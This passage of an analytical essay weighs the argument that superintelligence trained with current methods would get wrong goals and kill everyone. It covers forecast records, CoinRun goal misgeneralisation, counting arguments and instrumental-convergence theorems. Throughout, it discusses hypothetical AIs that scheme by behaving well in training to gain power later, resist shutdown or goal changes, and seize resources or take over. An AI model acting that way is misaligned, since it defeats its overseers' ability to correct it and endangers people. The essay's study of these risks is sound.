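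Ten years without a superintelligence wouldn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim. An onlooker would learn more from events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that one view gives a 60% chance that AI agents will seriously exceed their permissions this year, and the other gives 20%. An onlooker who began with 50% confidence in the first view should move to 75% if it happens and to 33% if it doesn't.

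### How the dated forecasts have done

People who predict when general AI will arrive have a poor record. Armstrong and colleagues found that timeline predictions varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's.

More recent forecasts have changed a lot within a few years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It. The estimate was 2031 in December 2024, according to Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions.

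Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off. They are right, but their examples are all cases where AI advances came sooner than people expected, and forecasters have also predicted advances too early.

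*AI 2027* is the best-known example of a warning with a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was closer to a mode (the single most likely year) than a median (the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened). A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less has 2027 as the mode, but still thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen that year.

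The two men's medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In April 2026, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding, including rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

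In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

In its latest update, in summer 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would become 28, moving the automation of coding to mid-2027. The group also acknowledged that some predictions were clearly wrong. As far as it knows, China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey the group had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no rise.

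The move from 65% to 70–90% is hard to interpret, because the authors also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They were encouraged that three forecasting methods gave similar dates, but they chose the inputs to all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased. Still, they disclosed all this and outsiders can redo the calculations, so their forecast can be checked more thoroughly than most undated warnings.

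They have also made their dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments wouldn't make the forecasts wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* could mislead readers as *AI 2027* did. Its scenario is a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### After a missed date

If 2027 ends without a superintelligence, anyone who was confident of that year will have been wrong. There will also be somewhat less reason to trust the timing model in *AI 2027*, including its assumptions about computing power, task length and how much AI speeds up its own development. But a missed date would not refute the claim that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Similarly, Szilard would still have been right about chain reactions if the Manhattan Project had taken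 twenty years.

People can also reject a date without dismissing the person who gave it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But Talking Points Memo quotes him calling Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

But a long enough delay could make the conditional claim irrelevant. If superintelligence is fifty years away, developers may well build it with other methods, which Yudkowsky and Soares's claim doesn't cover.

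A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back in good faith. If someone believes the risk is the same every year, their median date moves back one year for every year that passes. But people who say that superintelligence is getting closer should see the remaining time shrink. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about even odds of reaching a point of no return by 2030, ten years away. In January 2026 his median for expert-level AI was the end of 2030, five years away. The two milestones differ, but the remaining time seems to have shrunk over that period. Over 2025 alone it grew, because his median slipped by more than three years.

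Repeated slips should lower trust in a forecaster who was confident each time, or who reinterprets the prediction after the date has passed, as Camping did. The best protection is to say in advance what would count as a miss. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It lists several abilities, such as automating most white-collar work that people can do remotely. By its criteria, the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously has none of them by the start of July 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027, and specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

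How much a missed date matters also depends on why people believed the forecaster. Many people took Coxon seriously because he had worked inside two leading companies and they had not. If his dates pass without the events he predicted, they will have less reason to rely on his judgement about the danger too. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument that readers can examine, and someone else's missed deadline doesn't weaken it.

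## Why might current training methods give a superintelligence the wrong goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with three claims about AI training, each more doubtful than the one before: that training a system to do long, difficult jobs gives it goals, that its behaviour in training can't reveal which goals it has, and that those goals will almost certainly differ from what its developers intended.

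### Training to succeed

An AI that answers one question at a time doesn't need to pursue a goal. Repairing faults in large programs, however, takes hundreds of steps, and something unexpected nearly always goes wrong. An AI with a fixed list of responses fails at the first problem that isn't on the list. One that keeps track of the result it is after, notices when a step has failed and tries another way will succeed more often. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning therefore builds up this persistence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want".

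They use "want" only to describe behaviour. The chess engine Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and wins, so it is convenient to say it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), doubt that such a system contains a goal. They think an AI learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, which people then describe collectively as a goal. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect a more powerful version to find plans that fool the second network, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, and they expect a longer search to make the plans sillier rather than more cunning. They don't expect it to blackmail the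 hospital into cancelling all surgery, as someone might fear if they thought its goal was to avoid lawsuits.

This is a good reason not to assume that the network stores an explicit goal in one place. But no developer would keep a planner that never operates, and training on long tasks eliminates such systems. An AI that could run a company better than people do would have to act as though it were pursuing a goal in a wide range of circumstances, whatever was going on inside it. The first claim requires only that behavior. It doesn't follow that the AI would pursue its goal without limit, since people have goals too and few of them try to take over the world.

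### Many goals, one training record

Developers can score an AI's behaviour but not the motives behind it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or it might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. Each of these preferences leads to a red barn and earns the same score, so gradient descent won't favour one over another based on the results alone.

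Chatbots raise the same problem. "Do what really helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" lead to the same answer most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that the ratings don't clearly distinguish between the two goals. The ratings may even favor the second, because wherever raters make mistakes, pleasing them fits the scores better than helping them does.

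The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly every small black dot in a pond is a fly, so a frog that aims at black dots eats just as well as one that aims at flies, and natural selection favors neither. Fodor thought this was a problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope think it shows what is wrong with asking about true inner goals. They argue that the frog has no precise target. In their view, evolution and gradient descent don't have to supply one, as long as they produce something that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

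A frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving past can feed itself in its pond, but it will also snap at a dark pellet that someone rolls by. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives that happen to line up with helping would both behave well in ordinary cases. The difference between them matters only if the AI will face situations that training didn't cover. A superintelligence would face at least one, because it would be able to get its way against people's wishes, which no AI could do while developers were training it.

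### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have deliberately produced goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

In one video game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, and it became good at reaching the coin. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and missed the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned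 the same rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to get to the end, which seems to have been easier to learn.

The score in such a test can misleadingly suggest partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent did so almost as often, in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers watched it play, it continued past the coin.

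The agent had to jump and dodge in 100,000 different layouts, but it never had to choose between the coin and the end of the level. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar on a larger scale. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they observe that all good methods of prediction give similar answers. Any competent system will predict that a webcam pointed at the sky will next show blue, grey or black, and not plaid, because the sky is never plaid. Nothing in the world pushes an AI towards the right goals in the same way, so its abilities could carry over to new situations when its goals don't.

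The CoinRun failure was easy to fix, though. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. A participant in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay noted that moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes was enough. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level, rather than learning a rule that worked only in that section.

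The experiment shows that this failure can happen, and it also gives some reason to expect that developers can prevent it. They could prevent it here because they knew which two goals the training had failed to separate and could move the coin to separate them. With a superintelligence, they might not know which goals to separate. If one of the goals was "help people until it is safe to stop", the only decisive test would be to let the AI reach a position where it could safely stop helping.

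### Sugar and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it didn't give them the goal of spreading their genes. They had to eat and mate long before anyone could understand what a gene was, so they evolved cruder desires that usually had the right effect. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to, and may not know that this will keep it fed in winter. People like sweet food because sweetness used to be a sign of nourishment, and they like sex, which used to lead to children.

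People then built sugar refineries and invented contraception. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and men don't queue round the block to donate to sperm banks, although a donor could have dozens of children at almost no cost. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked their followers online whether they would pay a dollar for a million children around the world each to be born with one of their chromosomes. In genetic terms that is like having tens of thousands of children, and only about 51% of more than 1,500 people said yes. (They warn against taking the poll seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing".)

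Human intelligence gave people new ways to satisfy their desires, which widened the gap between what people want and what evolution favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to have the same effect in AI. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score soonest, which may be a simple impulse such as flattering the user. A weak AI with that impulse is mostly harmless, but a superintelligence might find ways to satisfy it that no longer involve being useful to anyone.

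Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution is a poor analogy for gradient descent because it shapes behaviour much less directly. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Similarly, an engineer who could adjust a learning program but not what it learns would be unlikely to control the results precisely. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, so its results should be much easier to predict from what goes into training.

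They think a better comparison is with how a person learns, and they write that "you do get what you train for". For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everybody regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably think so too.

Others have added that AI, unlike evolution, has developers. Kraus points out that nobody could pause natural selection to check its progress, set clever tests and make changes. Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding would be a closer parallel. He thought that if people had spent generations breeding other people for friendliness, the people they bred would quite likely be friendly, at least up to the current range of human ability.

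Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered the difference between genomes and parameters in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and they think it makes matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to specify a whole body and brain. It has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Evolution took a shortcut to producing people who seemed like good friends, by producing people who often really were good friends. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so its training depends less on that shortcut. The result could be an AI that says what a friend would say without caring about anyone, just as a writer can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

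The example of lending at interest is also weaker than it looks. S.K., who posted a line-by-line reply to Barnett and colleagues, objects that many cultures have condemned sex outside marriage just as firmly, and people have it anyway. Upbringing shapes what people say they believe more reliably than what they do when strongly tempted. Children also start with inborn social instincts, which a neural network lacks because it starts as random numbers.

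Barnett and colleagues are more convincing about how closely training can shape behaviour on the kinds of examples it contains. Evolution never had anything like that degree of control. But control over billions of parameters doesn't determine what a network will do in a situation unlike any of the examples. The CoinRun agent demonstrated this, even though gradient descent could adjust all of its parameters. The reply about friendship also somewhat weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case. If a narrow genome explains why humans became real friends, it may also explain why they ended up with crude desires for sugar and sex. A language model, unlike a squirrel's ancestors, has already learned a good deal about what people want before developers start rewarding it. Knowing what people want isn't the same as wanting it, but developers have a chance to connect the two that evolution never had.

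The analogy therefore shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want something else. But it is a single case, and the process differs from AI training in several ways, so we can't use it to estimate how often this would happen with AI.

### Counting goals

Some writers argue that training is almost certain to give an AI the wrong goals, not just that it could. They reason that very many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, but only a few of them are what people want, so training will probably produce one of the others.

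Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a version of this argument about AIs that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training as part of a plan to get power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because behaving well for now serves that goal, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. So there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict form of the argument. He finds a looser form more persuasive, in which training could produce a schemer in many ways, and the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

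Belrose and Pope respond with a parody about a network that has to learn to add two whole numbers, each below 10,000. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trains on 992 of the problems. Any function that gets those 992 right fits the training data, whatever answers it gives to the other 99,999,008. If all such functions were equally likely, the trained network would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. But real networks trained on this task learn to add.

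Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but no better than chance elsewhere, and they lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training avoids a huge number of bad solutions, and its results are not a random sample of everything that fits the training examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals provides no evidence about which goals training will produce. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

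Several AI safety researchers have answered that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training chooses settings of the parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network is like a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A program that memorises its training examples in a table might fill half the file, leaving 4 million bits that could take any value, so 2^4,000,000 different files would do the job. A program that simply adds might need 8,000 bits. The rest could take any value, which makes 2^7,992,000 files. Counted this way, the simple solution wins by an astronomical margin. In general, if *K* is the number of bits needed to specify a function, its share of the files is roughly proportional to

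2^(−*K*)

so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight. Nobody knows exactly how real networks measure simplicity, but they do seem to favour simple functions, and this kind of count correctly predicts that they can learn addition.

It also means that a defender of the argument about goals has to show that the wrong goals that fit the training record are, taken together, simple enough to outweigh the right one. Showing that many goals fit is no longer enough. The wrong goals may well be that simple. "Get to the end" was apparently easier for the CoinRun agent to learn than "get the coin", and "get good ratings" could be simpler than anything resembling human welfare.

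Probably the best defence came from Steven Byrnes, in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that an AI capable enough to scheme could behave perfectly in training whatever its goal, because behaving well would help it get what it wants later. Its behaviour in training therefore couldn't rule out wrong goals. The addition example is different, because a network that learned the wrong rule would eventually get a sum wrong.

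His argument assumes that the AI already understands its situation and plans far ahead. Byrnes accepts that this is well beyond the CoinRun agents, and he isn't sure it is a good way to think about today's best language models. He also accepts that scheming takes extra computation, because the AI must keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts against scheming to some degree. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly on a slight cue that it is safe. An AI also has to acquire a wrong goal before it becomes able to hide it. If good training has given it decent goals by then, it has no reason to scheme.

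### Unpredictable and yet predictably bad

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that an advanced AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Critics have asked how they can know that people won't like what an AI wants if nobody can predict what it will want.

There is no contradiction, as the example of the lottery ticket shows. To see what the argument needs, let *p*(*g*) be the probability that training produces a particular goal *g*, and let *S* be the set of goals that would leave people alive. Then

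P(the AI's goal leaves people alive) = the sum of *p*(*g*) over every *g* in *S*

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, each with a probability of 0.1%. Anyone who guesses the goal will be wrong 99.9% of the time. If *S* contains 10 of the goals, the chance of a goal that leaves people alive is 1%, and if it contains 600, the chance is 60%. The goal is equally unpredictable in both cases, so unpredictability is compatible with near certainty of a bad result but doesn't support it. The support has to come from *p*, the rule for how much weight each possibility gets, which mathematicians call a measure.

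*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show how much a probability can depend on the choice of measure, meaning which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Suppose you draw a straight line at random across a circle that has an equilateral triangle inside it, with all three corners on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If "at random" means joining two random points on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If it means picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If it means picking the line's midpoint at random from the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4. The puzzle has no single correct answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

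A reader replied that the problem hardly matters for AI, because goals that are friendly to people are a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, the author replied, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but clever animals with legs are common because evolution favours legs in many environments. The outcome for AI depends on whether training similarly favours goals that leave people alive, and the author thinks nobody knows how hard that is to arrange.

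The same reader then illustrated the point with invented numbers. He put the chance that a superintelligent network with random parameters would be friendly at one in 10^9999. He raised it to about 20% after accounting for pre-training on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The final estimate depends almost entirely on what training does rather than on the initial count.

The evidence is mixed on whether training gives an AI the goals its developers want. Training tends to find simple solutions, and human welfare is complicated. The ratings that developers use are also an imperfect guide to what they want. An AI that can revise itself might then move far from its original goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that small differences in how it does so could lead to dramatic differences in what it finally pursues. But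 developers can add examples wherever they find a gap, and what a model learns often carries over to new situations in the way they hoped. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay noted that language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples will also follow them in other languages. Anyone who argues that training almost never gives developers what they want has to explain these successes.

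In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sets out several hypotheses about what goals advanced AIs will have, explains why each is plausible and tries to quantify the uncertainty, though the scenario he was preparing, *AI 2027*, had to depict just one. Treating the question as open seems right given the evidence. We have good reasons to think that current methods could give a superintelligence goals its developers didn't intend, and that they might not find out in time. But we can't be nearly certain of this without a theory of how training favors some goals over others, which nobody has.

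The risk also depends on the size of *S*. If people would survive only under an AI whose goals matched theirs exactly, *S* is tiny, and even very good training might produce goals outside it. If an AI that cared about people only a little would still leave them alive, *S* is much larger, and training could go wrong in many ways and still produce an AI that lets people live.

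## Why would wrong goals lead to everyone's death?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone even if it weren't hostile to people. In their view, almost any goal gives a capable enough system reason to gather resources and prevent interference, and people couldn't survive what it would then do to the planet. They also think developers would get no second chance to correct the mistake.

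### Means that suit most ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would behave alike in certain ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody destroys it first, so it has a reason to survive whether or not survival is one of its goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since the change would probably mean fewer paperclips. Energy, money, computing power and better reasoning also help with nearly any goal.

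Bostrom added that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent AI built to make paperclips wouldn't necessarily conclude that the goal wasn't worth pursuing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in which the danger comes entirely from how a machine pursues a harmless goal. The machine has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it might turn the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

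### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total.

In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, a better-connected room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward for ever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The best of *n* states averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent with more options can expect more reward, even before anyone knows what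 the rewards are.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the better state on the right has 2/3.

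The theorem doesn't depend on the rewards being random. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state where the agent could stay instead gives a reward function that makes staying on the best choice. If a patient agent could end up permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each has a different reward, shutdown is best in only one in ten of the possible ways to assign those rewards. For the same reason, most reward functions for the video game *Pac-Man* favor avoiding ghosts, even without the game's usual score.

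The result assumes that the agent acts perfectly, knows which state it is in and faces a finite number of states, and that one part of its environment contains a relabelled copy of another. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, although developers try to choose good ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory from perfect agents to learned behaviour. In the original paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they didn't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

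The philosopher David Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states available to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A clever agent might realise that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, but then the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do.

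This is a good objection to the theorem as a forecast, but it weakens Omohundro's argument less. An agent that wants paperclips would avoid both Dreamland, which contains no paperclips, and shutdown. Its goal concerns the outside world, and it has to stay active there to achieve that goal.

### What survives the criticism

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examined a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. If two actions have different consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, so it has no general tendency to gather resources. Gallow did find tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve existing desires and to make choices that allow more choices later, but only in the sense that the agent is more likely to pick such options than if it chose at random. Gallow concludes that this is at best weak support for Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the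 default outcome.

Even the claim that a rational agent would preserve its goals is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that abandons a goal isn't being irrational, because it no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve.

Random desires are an odd model of a real AI's goals. Gallow's model gives every possible history of the world its own independent value, so an agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Real goals usually rank similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants more of something physical can nearly always use more matter and energy, though training might instead produce an agent whose goals make it careful with both.

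In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer one position to another if it offers everything the other does and more. But most real choices close off some options while opening others, so there may be no way to say which position is more powerful.

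Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other nine are equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, and the other nine have a chance of about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose A, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one should choose B, where the chance of getting it is 25%, compared with about 11% in A. Nobody can predict which position an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

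This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which is useful for almost every goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about one surrounded by strong rivals. He also notes that an agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any suggestion, each of them has complete control over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's.

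Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, which Bostrom's definition conflates. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI being willing to ruin humanity to gain power.

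Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and its answer was no, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since training rewards the right answer whatever motive produces it. But Thorstad is right that an AI with moral scruples wouldn't lose them just because power is useful.

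*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that extinction scenarios assume an AI with one overriding goal, whereas a mind with many values copes better in an unpredictable world. But having many values would protect people only if some of those values were about people. Humans have many values and have still driven other species extinct.

Instrumental convergence therefore holds only conditionally. An AI would probably seize near-absolute power if it had a real chance of succeeding, had goals that more resources would always help it achieve, and gave little weight to people. The thesis can't establish that a superintelligence would meet those conditions.

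### Death without malice

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes how an AI with the wrong goal could kill everyone as a side effect, but takes no position on whether it would. The paper examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. The argument is that people can't specify their values exactly, so the AI's goal will be slightly wrong. The AI would then have a reason to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can supply material or energy. People need those surroundings to live, and a powerful enough AI could overcome their attempts to restrain it.

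In one example, developers tell an AI to maximise the number of smiling humans. The AI finds that microscopic pictures of smiling humans count too, and that the best way to make more of them is to dismantle much of the Earth.

An AI can't kill everyone while it still depends on people to mine ore, make chips and run power stations. It first needs machines that can do all that work and also build more machines. After that, it no longer needs people, but they still occupy land and need breathable air and a tolerable temperature.

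Heat from industry alone could be fatal. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use kept doubling, it would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 doublings. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat to stay in balance. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), taking the average from about 15°C to about 70°C. This rough estimate leaves out changes in clouds and water vapour, but hardly anyone could live on a planet that hot.

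This argument depends on the AI continuing to expand. Kovarik and colleagues emphasise that their hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme, and they leave open whether any real AI could get that far. An AI whose only goal was to paint one barn red could paint it and stop. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, however, that even a modest goal can justify endless activity, because the agent could always use more resources to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. His argument applies only to an agent that pursues tiny gains in certainty and sees no reason to stop.

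### Reasons to leave people alive

Suppose a superintelligence is deciding whether to use the whole planet or leave people enough of it to live on. By its own standards, using everything is better if

*R* + *D* > *V* + *C*

*R* is the value of the extra resources to the AI, and *D* is the harm it expects from people if they remain. *V* is any value it gets from living people, and *C* is what it would use up or lose in displacing them, including losses from any retaliation.

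Trade could increase *V*. Economists have long known that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone worse. Suppose an AI can make 100 machine parts or do 100 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one part or do ten inspections. For each inspection the AI does, it makes one fewer part. If it instead gives a person half a part per inspection, it gains half a part each time, and the person earns five parts an hour rather than making one.

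Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that this theory compares trading with not trading, and doesn't consider the option of taking everything. A person's work might be worth less to the AI than the land and energy that keep the person alive. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull things, but tractors and lorries had made their work worth less than their feed. Trade would therefore protect people while the AI still needed them, or while fighting them would use more of its resources than trading with them, but neither condition has to last.

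*V* would also be higher if the AI cared slightly about people. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps partly because they care somewhat about foreigners' welfare. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system might lose very little by sparing people and leaving the planet alone.

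Defenders of the extinction claim answer that an AI would still need a reason to give up even a little to keep people alive. They add that it would have to care about actual people, not something that resembles them. If it liked friendly conversation, it could build something that is better company than people are, much as people who found wolves useful ended up with dogs.

This is a serious difficulty, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for actual people. Nobody knows whether any of that concern would survive in a superintelligence. It is also uncertain whether sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, because an AI that hasn't yet left the Earth has no other planet to use.

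Rival AIs could increase *C*. Kraus notes that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, and that many of them might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of those agents reliably, so the AIs could cooperate and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Rivalry makes a takeover harder, but it protects people only if some of the powerful AIs want to protect them. Otherwise the AIs might divide the planet among themselves.

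An AI could also reduce *D* without killing anyone. For example, it could take control of the chips and factories to stop people from building a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a serious threat to it. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that killing people might still take fewer resources, just as executing a criminal takes fewer than imprisoning one. In that case, the AI would restrict people instead of killing them only if its developers had managed to give it some concern for human life.

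The argument that humanity's loss of control would lead to extinction is weaker than the argument that wrong goals would cause this loss, because once people are powerless, killing them would do little more to prevent interference. The case for extinction depends mainly on whether the AI's goals favor using the resources people need to survive over keeping people alive.

### One try

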